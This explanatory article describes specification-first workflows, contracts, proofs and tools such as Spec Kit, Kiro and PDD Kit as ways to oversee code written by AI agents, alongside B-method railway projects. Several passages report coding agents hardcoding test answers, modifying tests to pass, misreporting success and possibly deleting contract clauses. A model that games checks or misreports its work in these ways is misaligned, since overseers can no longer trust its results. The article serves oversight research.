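# Specification-first workflows as oversight of autonomous coding agents

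## Specifications, proofs and the problem of reviewing agent-written code

A **coding agent** is an AI system that plans, writes, runs and changes software over many steps with little human direction. In a specification-first workflow, people first agree on a **specification**, a statement of what the software must do, separate from the code that does it. The agent then writes the code, and tests or a mathematical proof show whether the code meets the specification. Engineers of railway signals, aircraft and cloud services worked this way before coding agents existed, mostly where a failure could kill people or cost a great deal. Interest in using this workflow for agents comes from having too few people to review the code they write.

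### More code than people can read

At Meta, the average change that a person submitted grew by 105.9% in lines of code over a year, and the number of changes per developer rose by 51%. In *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta*, Adams, Banga and colleagues (2026) attribute more than 80% of the rise in changes per developer to agents. If the size and number figures cover the same changes, each developer now accounts for about three times as much code as a year earlier. The share of changes reviewed within 24 hours fell.

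*Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News* (Woodruff, 2026) summarises a working paper by the economists Fiona Chen and James Stratton on 655 firms. After a firm adopted coding agents, its code output rose by 44% and the time from submitting a change to approval rose by 56.1%, but bug reports per developer did not change significantly. Woodruff infers that reviewers still catch the extra mistakes but spend more time doing so. The economists estimate that review labour rose by 43.4%. Bug reports are a weak measure of harm, and the data does not include outages. But the increase in human time is clear enough, and it is consistent with *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026), which studied more than 100,000 developers. With all three generations of AI tools, up to autonomous agents, developers recorded 180% more code changes but only 30% more software releases.

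An approval also doesn't show that anyone read the code closely. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) describes a survey of 377 engineers and managers that was sponsored by a vendor of AI review tools. About 82% of respondents said that developers still review most or all AI-generated code by hand, though 58% said they understand the intent of such code but not every detail. In *Who Approved This?* (2026), an engineer at a financial technology startup reported usually reading a good part of a change, "but not every line". Projects also merge human-written code without review. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) found that the average project merged 34.5% of its agent-written changes with no human review, against 30.5% of its human-written ones.

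### Tests by the author of the code

When people cannot read the code, they rely on its tests. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) describes oversight of long agent tasks as reduced to the test suite, which the agent often writes too. *Testing with Coding Agents* (Milanese, Salzano and colleagues, 2026) compared 114,134 merged changes in 391 Java projects and found that those with agent involvement touched test code about as often as the others (60.1% against 59.4%).

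The weakness is in the oracle, the expected result that a test compares with what the code actually does. *Can Coding Agents Write and Transpile Unit Tests* (2026) examined one model's reasoning and found that it took its expected results from the existing code. Such tests pass even when the code has bugs. Writing tests from the specification alone avoids this problem, but models then misread the specification. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026), four models wrote test suites this way, and a correct human-written program passed only 30–56% of the suites.

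*FeatureArc* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined how well an agent's own tests indicate that its code works. Ten agents extended software features through several stages, and hidden tests scored each stage. The agents ended 73.8% of stages with their own tests passing. Of those stages, 52.7% passed the hidden tests for the new behaviour, barely more than the 50.4% rate over all stages. Failing self-tests also helped little. In 321 of the 367 stages with such failures, the agent attributed the failure to an unrelated or pre-existing problem, but it had checked this by running the same test on the starting code in only 23 of those 321 stages.

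### A short statement and a long proof

Under the specification-first proposal, people review a short specification instead of the code. Miranda (2026), in *Asking the Right Question*, takes the idea from mathematics. Fermat's Last Theorem is short to state, but its proof fills hundreds of pages. If mathematicians write both the statement and the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof, a person only has to confirm that the Lean statement expresses the theorem. *Modern Software Engineering with Verification Agents* (2026) applies the same idea to programs. Instead of auditing 5,000 lines of agent-written code, an engineer could check a 25-line formal specification and leave the rest to a machine. The line counts illustrate the hoped-for reduction in reading and were not measured.

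A **formal specification** is written in a language with exact mathematical meaning, so that a machine can check code or designs against it. A **verifier**, such as Dafny, Verus, Lean or Rocq, is a program that accepts code only with a proof that the code meets its specification. The proof can be far longer than the code. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (Donaldson, 2026) reports that the proofs for seL4, an operating-system kernel of 8,700 lines, run to around 165,000 lines. People can trust the result without reading the proofs, but writing them took so much work that the method stayed rare for decades. Donaldson, who shifted most of his work to random testing after years of struggling to make formal methods scale, now thinks AI may change this, since models have become good at writing proofs and a conventional program can reject the bad ones.

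### The contract of a sorting function

Take a function that sorts a list of whole numbers. Its formal specification is a **contract**, which consists of a **precondition** (what must hold before the function runs) and a **postcondition** (what must hold after it returns). Call the input list *a* and the output list *b*. Any finite list is a legal input, so there is no precondition. The postcondition has two parts:

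1. The output is in order: for all positions *i* < *j* in *b*, *b*[*i*] ≤ *b*[*j*].
2. The output holds the same elements, equally often: every number occurs in *b* exactly as many times as in *a*.

The whole contract takes three lines in Dafny. *Dafny. Slide set 020 Arrays* (Norvell, 2020) gives a close variant for sorting an array in place.

```
method Sort(a: seq<int>) returns (b: seq<int>)
  ensures forall i, j :: 0 <= i < j < |b| ==> b[i] <= b[j]
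  ensures multiset(b) == multiset(a)
```

A multiset is an unordered collection that keeps count of repeats. For the input [5,3,7], the output [3,5,7] satisfies the contract because 3 ≤ 5, 3 ≤ 7 and 5 ≤ 7, and each number occurs once in both lists. The list [5,3,7] fails the first part because it is out of order. The lists [3,5] and [3,5,5] are in order but fail the second part, so without that part, a function that loses or invents data could satisfy the contract. For whole numbers, exactly one output satisfies both parts for each input.

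Checking one output is easy, but the verifier needs an argument that covers every list, and that argument depends on the code. Suppose the agent writes a selection sort that copies *a* into *b* and sets a counter *k* to 0. It then finds the smallest number from position *k* onward, swaps it into position *k*, adds 1 to *k*, and repeats until *k* equals the length *n*. On [5,3,7], the first pass swaps 3 to the front, giving [3,5,7]. The next two passes change nothing because 5 and 7 are already in place.

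The proof rests on an **invariant**, a condition that must hold in every state a system can reach. A loop invariant must hold each time the program returns to the top of a loop. Here it has three clauses: the first *k* numbers of *b* are in order; none of them is larger than any number after them; and *b* has the same multiset as *a*. From the code, the contract and the invariant, the verifier generates **proof obligations**, logical statements that must all have proofs before the code counts as correct:

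- *The invariant holds at the start.* With *k* = 0 there are no first numbers to be out of order, and *b* is a copy of *a*.
- *Each pass preserves it.* The number that moves into position *k* is at least as large as everything before it, by the second clause, so the front part stays in order. It is also the smallest of the remainder, so nothing after it is smaller. A swap changes no counts.
- *The invariant gives the postcondition at the end.* When *k* = *n*, the "first *k* numbers" are the whole list, which is therefore in order and has the right elements.
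- *The loop ends.* The quantity *n* − *k* falls by 1 on every pass and cannot go below 0.

The step that finds the smallest number needs its own small contract, and the verifier must also prove that the program never reads past the end of the list. The proof uses induction over passes of the loop, so it holds for a list of any length and does not depend on the example values 5, 3 and 7.

Dafny passes such obligations to a solver, which searches for proofs automatically. In Lean or Rocq, a person or an agent supplies the proof, and a small core program checks each step. The person who wanted a sorting function reads only the three lines above, not the loop or the invariant.

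Larger systems need **refinement**, which means replacing an abstract description with a more concrete one whose every behaviour the abstract one allows. If the list holds customer records and the specification calls for order by surname, two customers named Smith may come out in either order. A program that always keeps them in their original order refines that specification, because the specification permits that order. Refinement can take many steps, from a page of rules down to fast code. The essay *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?*, from the team that builds Lean, recommends a particularly simple case, in which people and an AI write a slow program that is obviously correct, and the AI then writes a fast one and proves the two equivalent.

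### What testing, model checking and proof cover

Testing covers only the inputs that someone tries. A million random lists without a failure are good evidence that a sorting function works, but they cannot rule out a bug that appears only on a list nobody ran. Still, testing checks the compiled program on a real machine, and Donaldson found that random testing exposed bugs in industrial systems of millions of lines, where proof was infeasible. A contract makes testing stronger because the tester can run the function on any list and check the two postconditions, without needing an expected result that an agent might have copied from the code.

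Model checking explores every state that a system can reach, usually within limits that the user sets, and returns the steps that lead to any violation it finds. For the sorting function, a user might check all 3,906 lists of up to five elements drawn from five values. This shows whether the function meets its specification for those lists, but it would miss a bug that appears only in longer ones. Raising the limits soon becomes impractical if the checker takes inputs one at a time, because there are about 10<sup>96</sup> lists of ten 32-bit numbers. Some encodings treat many states at once, but the number of states typically grows exponentially with the number of components, as Donaldson explains. The method suits designs of protocols and distributed systems, where a short description can omit most of the detail and the mistakes lie in rare orderings of events.

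A proof covers all inputs that the precondition allows, but it requires writing the invariants and the argument. A failed proof is hard to interpret because the code may be wrong, the invariant may be too weak, or the solver may have run out of time. Donaldson describes proofs in tools like Dafny that stop working after someone renames a variable.

### Proving the wrong thing

**Verification** checks whether code meets its specification, while **validation** checks whether the specification is what people wanted, which no proof can establish. Lahiri (2026), in *Intent Formalization*, gives the example of a request to remove duplicates from a list. For [1,2,3,2,4], one person would expect [1,2,3,4] and another [1,3,4], with both 2s gone. Either reading can be written as a precise contract, and an agent can prove its code correct against the one the user did not mean. **Specification fidelity**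 is how well a formal specification captures the intended requirement. Fedorin (2026), in *So You Want to Build a Mainstream Formally Verifiable Language*, stresses that it is entirely separate from whether the program obeys the specification, and Lahiri adds that the user is the only final authority on it.

*The Prover Is the Judge* (2026) describes a project in which agents wrote security software with machine-checked proofs. One encoder still had a defect because its specification did not match the published standard. Standard test data, trials with other software and human review of the specifications found defects that the proofs had not detected.

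A proof also depends on a **trusted base**, which is everything that must be correct for its conclusion to hold for the running program. This includes the verifier, the compiler that turns the code into machine instructions, the model of the hardware and any stated assumptions. Lean's part of this base is small because its core checker is a few thousand lines long, and other people have independently rewritten the checker as a cross-check.

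### From intent to running system

The whole workflow is a chain of six steps, and different tools automate different stretches of it.

1. *Intent.* People want something, and much of what they want is unwritten.
2. *Specification.* A person or an agent writes it down, in prose or in a formal language.
3. *Human check.* Someone who knows the intent compares the specification with it.
4. *Code and proof.* The agent writes the code and the evidence that it meets the specification, and a verifier or a test suite checks that evidence.
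5. *Acceptance gate.* An automatic step decides whether the agent's change may be merged into the product.
6. *Running system.* The compiled code meets real hardware, real users and software that nobody verified.

A verifier is strict at the fourth step only. If the third fails, the later ones faithfully deliver the wrong program.

Whether the chain gives people better control is an empirical question, and a useful measure is the number of defects caught per hour of human attention. Those hours should include writing and checking specifications as well as reading code and chasing false alarms. This measure is more useful than the amount of code that passes a human approver, which, as *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out, does not measure the depth of review or the defects that escaped. Comparisons have to hold the hours equal, because the rate can favor a shorter, less thorough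 review. Suppose a program contains 20 defects. A reviewer who spends two hours and finds the two easiest catches one an hour. A reviewer who spends ten hours and finds eight catches fewer per hour but leaves a safer program, with 12 defects remaining instead of 18.

The planted defects must include the kinds that an agent has reason to hide. An agent finishes its task by passing the checks, so a shortcut that passes them works as well for it as doing the task properly. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), from MIRI, a research institute concerned with AI risk, describes agents that write the test answers directly into the code. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* found severe misrepresentation of success in around 2% of 8,600 real sessions. A trial that plants only honest mistakes would make any method that relies on the agent's own account of its work look better than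 it is.

Few organisations could calculate the measure today. In the survey that Kerner describes, 22% of respondents said their organisations track defects that reach production. *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026) describes a project that did keep such records. Over five weeks, one researcher directed a group of agents in building a chain of verified software and a processor. The researcher reserved human attention for "statements, designs, and rulings", and logged the human hours and more than 250 caught errors. No incorrect proof entered the project's record. However, no second team read the same code line by line, so the log cannot be used to determine whether spending those hours on line-by-line review would have caught more errors.

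## How specification-first workflows run, from written plans to proved contracts

Current tools differ mainly in what happens when an agent departs from the specification. GitHub's Spec Kit uses text files, so nothing happens unless a person notices. Amazon's Kiro adds executable tests, which reveal a departure if one of them happens to trigger it. A prototype called PDD Kit uses contracts enforced by a verifier, which rejects code that breaks the contract because such code has no valid proof. Teams can also combine these methods.

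### Text files that the agent reads

Spec Kit is an open-source toolkit that makes a coding agent write down what it will build before it builds anything. Microsoft's *Diving Into Spec-Driven Development With GitHub Spec Kit* (2025) explains that if nobody decides beforehand what to build and why, the code becomes the de facto specification, and code is a poor medium for negotiating requirements.

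GitHub's *Spec-driven development with AI* divides the work into four phases. First, a person describes the goal, and the agent expands it into a specification that states who will use the software and what counts as success. The person then adds technical constraints, such as company security rules, and the agent writes a plan. Next, the agent splits the plan into tasks small enough to test separately, such as a registration step that checks the format of email addresses. Finally, it writes the code. The person should check each result before the next phase begins. Planning produces plain text files, which Liberty (2026), in *GitHub Spec Kit*, lists as constitution.md, spec.md, plan.md and tasks.md. By May 2026, GitHub counted 30 integrations with coding agents for Spec Kit and more than 106,000 stars, which are roughly bookmarks by users of its site.

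GitHub calls these specifications "executable" because an agent can turn them into code, but a text file cannot block code that contradicts it. *Formal Verification for AI-Generated Java* (Eisele, 2026) argues more generally that written instructions give an agent a goal, but a team still needs checks that can reject a change. Teams can add some checks to Spec Kit through extensions. *GitHub Spec Kit takes off as antidote to piecemeal vibe coding* (Visual Studio Magazine, 2026) mentions extensions that review finished code or trace requirements to tests.

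The files also take time to read. GitHub concedes that "walls of text can be tedious". *Chopin*, from its research group GitHub Next, puts silent reading at 238 words a minute and a leading model's output at around 4,500 tokens (word fragments) a minute, about 15 times as fast. Agent-written plans save attention only if they are much shorter than the code and people read them.

### Tests that come from the specification

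An acceptance test checks one agreed example, such as a customer with an expired card who must not be able to place an order. A property-based test checks a general rule on many randomly generated inputs. Kiro, Amazon's coding tool, derives such rules from written requirements.

The requirements follow EARS, a set of sentence patterns such as "WHEN this happens, THE system SHALL do that". Kiro's *Requirements analysis* describes an optional step that checks them for mistakes before the agent designs anything. A language model translates each requirement into logic several times, and a solver groups the translations that are logically equivalent. If nearly all fall into one group, Kiro adopts that reading. If a few groups dominate, Kiro finds a situation in which the two largest give different results and asks the user about it. For example, "remove the record" of a house or flat could mean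 erasing the record or hiding it and keeping it for audit. If the translations are spread across many groups, someone has to reword the requirement.

The solver also searches for rules that conflict and for situations that no rule covers. The user receives each finding as a question and can either keep the requirement or change it in a stated way. The user can let another language model answer, but then no person has settled what the requirement means. Kiro's developers admit that the tool lacks much of the knowledge that people in a field never write down, for example that nobody can cancel an order before submitting it. Without that knowledge, the solver reports problems that cannot arise.

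Kiro's *Does your code match your spec?* follows one requirement through to a test. The requirement is that no two directions in a traffic-light simulator may show green at once. Kiro restates this as the property that at most one direction is green after any sequence of operations. It then writes a generator of random sequences, and the testing library runs the program on 100 of them. If one fails, the library shortens it to a minimal sequence that still fails, which makes the mistake easier to find.

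A simulator whose lights stay red forever would pass this test, because it never shows two greens. Kiro's *Correctness with Property-based tests* says that a weak property can pass while the behaviour is wrong, and describes the tests as evidence rather than proof. The tests are optional by default. After a failure, the agent may correct the code on its own, or the developer decides whether the code, the test or the requirement was wrong. Who decides matters, because weakening a test also makes it pass. Amazon's announcement, reprinted in SMEStreet's *Kiro Rolls Out New IDE Features For Smarter Spec-Based Coding*, says that models often "game" a task by modifying the tests.

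People who cannot read code can still state checkable rules. *FlowCheck* (Wu, 2026) lets them use an application's own screens to specify where information should go, for example that a name typed into a form should appear in a list. A conventional analysis program then checks the code against these rules. In four agent-written applications, FlowCheck flagged all 30 planted violations with no false alarms, and three language models looking for bugs in the same code did worse. The experiment tested only whether the tool checks stated rules correctly, so it remains unclear whether users would think of the right rules.

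Older software often has no specification. Microsoft Research's *DeepTest* (2026) infers one from the project, tests the code against it, and reports dozens of bugs found and fixed this way. A mismatch may mean that either the code or the inferred specification is wrong, so a person who knows what the software is meant to do still has to judge which.

Some requirements can't be checked with a test, such as whether a set of tests is sufficient. In *'Trust but verify'; or, 'the correctness ratchet'*, Matsakis (2026) has the agent record its reasons and the inputs it relied on for these requirements. The acceptance gate checks that the record exists and that the inputs are accurate. If an input changes, the gate fails until the agent reconsiders. Nothing checks the reasons, though another agent can reread them later.

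### PDD Kit: from a team's answers to a proof

PDD stands for proof-driven development. GitHub Next and Microsoft Research published PDD Kit in November 2026 as a prototype. Lavaee, Philipose and colleagues (2026), in *PDD Kit*, start from four complaints about how teams check agent-written code:

1. Plans do not bind the agent. It may skip a case that the team cared about, and nothing flags the omission.
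2. The agent's tests fit the code it wrote, which may differ from the code the team wanted.
3. Line-by-line review does not scale to features of tens or hundreds of thousands of lines, so reviewers skim and approve.
4. A model that writes its own formal specification tends to choose statements that are easy to prove and rule out almost nothing. Lavaee and colleagues call this "vibe verification".

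A strict verifier is not enough for human control. *Lean Squad* (Syme, 2026) describes agents that choose what to specify, write the specifications and prove them in Lean with almost no human involvement. Across three codebases the agents proved more than 1,200 theorems, and the work exposed real bugs in software that flies a drone. But the number of theorems is weak evidence that the software does what the team wants, because no person chose the theorems.

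PDD Kit therefore puts people before the proof. Its developers use the example "Only admin accounts get admin tokens", where a token is the digital pass that a program issues at login. PDD Kit writes contracts in Verus, which adds them to the programming language Rust. A simplified contract for this rule could look like this:

```
fn login(account: &Account) -> (token: Token)
    ensures token.is_admin ==> account.is_admin
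```

The arrow `==>` means "implies", so an ordinary account can never get an admin token from this function. But a function that never issues admin tokens would also satisfy the contract, and it would lock out the administrators. Replacing `==>` with `==` prevents this, but then every administrator gets full powers at every login, and some teams would prefer ordinary powers by default. Verus can enforce either version, but the team has to choose which one.

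1. *Questions.* PDD Kit works inside Chopin, GitHub Next's shared planning document, where people and agents write together and a log keeps the decisions. The agent reads the existing code and asks what a careful reviewer would ask. The team decides the answers. The agent can change only the questions and its explanations, but a case that neither the agent nor the team raises stays undecided.

2. *The intent artifact.* The agent records the answers in a document that links plain language to the later contracts. The document also marks a trusted boundary around whatever the proof will take for granted. The agent drafts and revises, and the team decides what the document should state.

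3. *Approval.* Two reviewers must approve the plan. This decision belongs to people, and a later change of intent should come back to them.

4. *Contracts.* PDD Kit turns the parts of the intent that allow it into Verus clauses. The agent has the most influence here, because it can choose between `==>` and `==`. Users need no background in formal methods, so a reviewer may approve the right sentence and never notice that the clause is weaker.

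5. *Proof.* The coding agent may rewrite the code and the proof as often as it likes, and Verus decides whether the proof holds. If the specification contradicts itself, the team gets the contradiction back as a decision to make. This step constrains the agent only if it cannot quietly edit the contracts, since deleting a clause is easier than proving it.

6. *Tests and gap review.* Some parts lie beyond the proof, such as a cryptography library from another supplier or a user interface. PDD Kit runs tests on these, and a language model looks for gaps, which go back to the coding agent to fix. The tests and the model decide what passes, so the assurance is weaker than for the proved parts.

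7. *Merge.* The proposed change arrives with a receipt, and each result carries a label for the kind of verification behind it. A person reads the receipt and decides whether to merge. Osmani (2026), in *Agentic Verification*, describes the same shift in the reviewer's job, from reading only code changes to reviewing evidence as well.

A diagram by Lavaee and colleagues shows a longer planning stage and a much shorter merge than in ordinary agent development. Its caption describes the widths as "illustrative, not measured", so the diagram shows a hoped-for use of human time and is not evidence of a saving. Le Fil IA's *Vérification formelle d'applications web full-stack écrites par des agents, avec PDD Kit* (2026), a machine-written summary of Microsoft Research's own post, describes one trial. The team verified the login code of a demonstration shop and found existing bugs. The developer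 reviewed the intent and did not read the generated code line by line. Login rules are a favourable case because people can state them briefly and the login code is a small part of the shop.

### The case for proof

In *Prediction*, the computer scientist Kleppmann (2025) argued for replacing human review with proof, almost a year before PDD Kit appeared. The seL4 operating-system kernel took 20 person-years to prove, or about half a person-day for each line of code. For most software, the expected cost of bugs was lower than the cost of such a proof. Language models make proofs cheaper, and "It doesn't matter if they hallucinate nonsense", Kleppmann writes, because the proof checker rejects an invalid proof and the agent has to try again. Kleppmann expects people to stop looking at generated code, as they already ignore the machine code that a compiler produces.

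The comparison with compilers is only partly right, because a source program fixes nearly everything the compiled program will do, whereas a contract can leave a lot open. The login contract doesn't specify how long a token lasts or what the program logs, so an agent could choose badly on both and still pass. Kleppmann accepts that "the challenge will move to correctly defining the specification", but considers this progress, since writing a specification is much easier than writing a proof by hand. Crichton (2026), in *Proof-Oriented Programming in Verus vs. Lean*, wrote the specifications for a small data structure largely by hand and used AI heavily for the proofs.

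Leonardo de Moura, the creator of Lean, puts more weight on independence, writing in *When AI Writes the World’s Software, Who Verifies It?* that a formal specification "defines what 'correct' means independently of the AI that produced the code". An attacker, or an agent that optimises for passing tests, can study a fixed test suite and write code that fails only in cases the tests don't cover. De Moura's example is encryption code whose running time varies slightly with the secret key. It gives the right answers and passes every test, but leaks the key to anyone who measures the time. Trying to prove that the running time is constant would expose the flaw, provided that someone had thought to include that requirement in the specification.

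De Moura wants an open-source verifier that no single vendor controls, since a company that supplies both the AI and the check has a conflict of interest. Verus partly meets this standard. Its developers come from eleven institutions, though one is Microsoft Research, and Microsoft owns GitHub. De Moura also expects specification to make people think about the design, as writing code by hand used to do by slowing them down. Agents remove that friction, and "mathematical friction", the work of stating exactly what the code must do, would replace it.

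De Moura's main demonstration also shows how much a proof's value depends on the statement chosen. An AI agent rewrote the compression library zlib in Lean and proved that decompressing compressed data always returns the original, for inputs below one gibibyte. A "compressor" and "decompressor" that both leave their input unchanged would satisfy the same statement. The agent's version also passed the library's existing tests, which is separate evidence that it handles the zlib format.

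Miranda frames the argument in terms of oversight: "Let the verifier check the answer; let the human check the question." Miranda reports that colleagues worry about students who are confident in results they cannot explain. Even when there is a proof, people still need to read the statement, definitions and assumptions carefully. Miranda writes that "a wrong statement with a valid proof is worse than no proof at all", and Lavaee and colleagues make nearly the same point about a green checkmark on the wrong specification.

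Miranda wants the person to understand the formal statement, whereas Kiro hides its logic and PDD Kit requires no formal training. Hiding the logic lets many more people take part, including the product managers and designers who often know the intent best. But it also leaves a model to translate that intent into logic, so at least one reviewer should be able to read the formal statement of any contract that matters.

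### How much to specify

An essay from the technology publisher O'Reilly argues that a middle amount of specification takes the least total effort. A one-line prompt is quick to write, but someone then has to review each attempt, explain what was missing and ask again. Full formal specification takes a lot of work at the start. A few examples, limits and executable checks are enough to remove most of the repeated review. The best amount varies with the task. Routine data handling should have more specification because its rules are stable and easy to test. Work that passes from one agent to another should also have more, because a misunderstanding can grow at each handover. Exploratory work should have less, mainly limits on what must not happen.

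The essay also recommends that people review the specification before any code exists, ideally after a second agent has looked for ways to meet the written criteria while violating the intent. Once the code and tests exist, it recommends cutting the specification down, because an old design document gives the agent a second, outdated set of instructions that it may try to follow along with the new ones. The team should keep the reasons, safety limits and outside commitments, and delete prose that only restates the code.

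Others object to the whole approach. In the essay's summary, they think "Detailed specs are old-world overhead now" and that it is better to give the model a rough goal and fix what comes back. Many software teams replaced long planning phases with short cycles years ago, because people often discover what they want only when they see working software. GitHub Next's account of Chopin gives this complaint some support, since people could adjust decisions along the way when they wrote the code. With agents they cannot, so GitHub Next considers good planning at the start "much more critical".

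Spec Kit's developers say a team can change course simply by updating the specification, regenerating the plan and letting the agent do the rest. Singh, in *One year of Kiro*, quotes a hackathon participant whose specifications "absorbed the change cleanly" when the project changed direction, though this is one testimonial in a company's anniversary post. The claim is convincing for the code, which an agent can rewrite easily, but less so for the human work, because someone must also check the revised specification. In PDD Kit, a changed rule should also go back to the reviewers and then needs a new proof. Strong contracts therefore suit rules that rarely change. A team can keep the planning short by specifying and releasing one small feature at a time.

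One engineer's experience suggests where full rigour is worth the effort. Brooker (2026), in *A Correctness Approach for Modern Systems Software*, used Kiro to build a lock client, a component that lets only one of many machines act at a time. Brooker spent about three hours on it and Kiro about a day, and Brooker read none of the implementation. Proofs cover critical properties of the core code, and simulations test how it behaves under machine and network faults. Brooker also deliberately altered the work to confirm that the proofs and tests would fail, which guards against checks that accept anything. Brooker expects the lowest bug density of a 30-year career, but there is no defect count yet to support this. The rule that only one machine may hold the lock is short, stable and important to everything built on top of it. Brooker would not require this much rigour for most business logic.

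## Rail signalling: refining a checked model into code

Many railway signalling rules resemble the one behind Brooker's lock client, in that two trains must not be on the same stretch of track, just as two machines must not hold the same lock. French engineers have checked signalling software mathematically since the 1980s, and since the 1990s they have built some of it by writing a formal specification first and proving the code against it. They did this without AI, in teams that wanted the software to be safe, so their record shows what the workflow can achieve under good conditions.

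### SACEM and the origin of the B method

SACEM supervises the speed of trains on line A of the RER, a suburban railway in Paris. Its development began in 1977 and produced more than 60,000 lines of safety-related code. The operator, RATP, began to doubt that the software was safe. According to Bonvoisin's *25 years of Formal Methods at RATP*, engineers then worked backwards from the finished code to a mathematical model, with the help of the computer scientist Jean-Raymond Abrial. They found about 20 unsafe scenarios and corrected them before passenger service began in 1989.

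ter Beek, Fantechi and colleagues (2026), in *A History of Formal Methods in Railways*, write that other checks had missed major safety problems that this work uncovered. That is strong evidence for having experts restate a program precisely. It is weaker evidence for writing the specification first, because here the code already existed, and nobody gave a second team the same time to search for faults in another way.

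RATP concluded that the model should come first next time. It joined the national railway, a research institute and industrial partners in funding the development of Atelier B, a working tool for Abrial's next method, B.

### From requirements to Ada

Lecomte (2023), in *Teaching and Training in Formalisation with B*, describes how a project moves from prose to code:

1. *Requirements.* Engineers describe in natural language what the software must do.
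2. *Abstract model.* They restate this in B, a language based on set theory and logic. Each module has variables, an invariant and operations that change the variables. The tool generates proof obligations to show that the starting state satisfies the invariant and that every operation preserves it.
3. *Refinement.* The engineers replace abstract data and operations with more concrete ones, often over several steps, and prove each step.
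4. *Implementation.* The last refinement uses only B0, a subset of B that a code generator can translate into a programming language. B0 has concrete data types and leaves no choices open.
5. *Translation.* A program converts the B0 text into an ordinary programming language. The Paris projects used Ada, which is common in safety-critical systems.

Proofs cover every step from the abstract model to the B0 text. The first step, writing the abstract model, has no proof because it starts from prose. The last step, translating B0 into code, depends on the translator, which is part of the trusted base along with the compiler and the processor.

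Railway engineers guard against faults in the trusted base by duplicating it. *Applying a Formal Method in Industry* (Lecomte, Deharbe and colleagues, 2020) describes a platform from CLEARSY, the company that maintains Atelier B. One tool chain translates the model into C and compiles it with a standard compiler, while a second chain uses a compiler that CLEARSY wrote for the purpose. Two processors each run both versions and compare all four results. If the results differ, the faulty processor restarts. A translation error can therefore cause harm only if both chains make the same error.

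### A set becomes an array

In one of Lecomte's training exercises, software must work out which fixed sections of a railway line, called blocks, are occupied. Each block has a trackside detector, with more at the borders between blocks. The detectors are imprecise near the borders and sometimes fail, so the safety rule is cautious and counts a block as occupied if its own detector or one at its border reports a train.

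Let *D* be the set of blocks that the detectors report in this way, and *S* the set that the software treats as occupied. The safety rule is *D* ⊆ *S*, meaning that every block in *D* is also in *S*. A program that always marks every block as occupied would satisfy this rule, just as permanently red traffic lights would pass Kiro's test.

The shuttle at Roissy airport near Paris has software of this kind, and *Using B as a High Level Programming Language in an Industrial Project* (2021) gives excerpts from its model. The engineers stated the calculation exactly and included the safety rule as a separate property to prove. In simplified form, the calculation is *S* := *S* ∪ *D*, which adds the reported blocks (*D*) to those already marked (*S*). This assumes that a separate operation frees blocks after trains leave.

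A set is convenient for reasoning, but the program stores an array *A* with one true-or-false entry per block. A **linking invariant** states how the two correspond:

```
J(S, A):   S = { b | A[b] = true }
```

The concrete program goes through the blocks in *D* and sets the entry for each to true. To show that this refines the set operation, the engineers must prove the following:

```
I(S) ∧ P(S) ∧ J(S, A) ∧ T(A, A′)  ⇒  ∃ S′ · ( U(S, S′) ∧ J(S′, A′) )
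```

*I* is the invariant of the abstract model and *P* is the operation's precondition. *T* describes the steps the program can take from *A* to *A*′, and *U* describes the steps the abstract model allows from *S* to *S*′. In words, if the abstract and concrete states correspond and the program takes a step, the abstract model must allow a step to a state that corresponds to the program's new one. The program must also finish whenever the precondition holds, and any output must be one that the abstract operation allows. A similar obligation covers the starting state.

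With four blocks and a train in block 2, *S* = {2} and *A* = [false, true, false, false]. The detectors then report block 3 as occupied. The abstract operation gives *S*′ = {2, 3}, and the program gives *A*′ = [false, true, true, false]. Entries 2 and 3 of *A*′ are true, matching *S*′, so the states still correspond.

The general proof, which covers any number of blocks, is almost as short. After the program runs, *A*′[*b*] is true exactly when *A*[*b*] was already true or *b* is in *D*. The blocks with true entries are therefore those in *S* ∪ *D*, the set that the abstract operation produces.

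If a programmer clears the array before entering the new reports, *A*′ in the same example becomes [false, false, true, false], which corresponds to {3}. The abstract operation allows only {2, 3}, so no suitable *S*′ exists and the proof fails. In service, this mistake would make block 2 appear free while a train was still in it.

The Roissy engineers had tools that automatically applied standard refinements such as this one. The tools generated 118,000 of the project's 184,000 lines of B, but made the resulting code about 10% less efficient.

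### Line 14

Line 14 of the Paris Métro opened in October 1998 as the city's first driverless line. Its safety-critical software locates trains, limits their speed, triggers the brakes and communicates with the platform doors. Behm, Benoit and colleagues described the project in a 1999 paper, *Météor*. The engineers wrote 115,000 lines of B, from which a translator produced 86,000 lines of Ada. They had to prove 27,800 lemmas and guide the prover by hand through about 2,250 of them (8%).

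The project's engineers did not test small parts of the safety-critical code in isolation (unit testing). According to ter Beek and colleagues, proofs replaced these tests, but engineers still tested the assembled software and the whole system. Those later tests and the first period of operation revealed no bugs in the proved software.

Lecomte and colleagues report none since then either. They work for CLEARSY, which has a commercial interest in the result, but the customer was also impressed. CLEARSY's *Extension of Line 14 of the Paris Metro* (2024) quotes a RATP manager who in 1998 called the software "almost perfect the first time". The record is remarkable for a program of this size, but nobody built the same system by conventional means for comparison, so we cannot separate the effect of proof from that of skilled engineers and a cautious customer.

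The project's division of work is as relevant to coding agents as the mathematics. One team developed the software, another supported the developers, and a third validated the result, so the people who had to finish the software did not judge whether it was acceptable.

When the prover gets stuck, an engineer can add a new rule of inference. A false rule, such as *x* − *y* = *y* − *x*, could let the prover accept a wrong braking distance, so the project checked the added rules. At Roissy, a second prover confirmed 243 of 290 rules, and people confirmed 27 with some help from a tool and 20 by hand. For rules that no prover can confirm, Atelier B's procedure requires a written proof and a third-party review.

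The other control was a ban on editing the generated Ada, because a direct fix could introduce behaviour that no proof had covered. Any change had to start in the B model and go through proof and translation again.

### Comparing the model with the requirements

Behm and colleagues called the comparison of the formal model with the informal requirements the most important validation step, but they could not automate it. If the requirements include stopping trains before closed signals and the model omits one type of signal, every proof can succeed even though the software is wrong.

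At Roissy, the specification documents ran to 230 pages and the abstract model to about 39,000 lines, including 11,000 lines of simple routines for reading and looping over data. The generated Ada had 158,000 lines, so reviewing the model instead of the code cut the reading to about a quarter. A complete train-control unit has too many rules for the 25-line specification that advocates of verification agents imagine, though that length may be enough for a sorting function or a lock.

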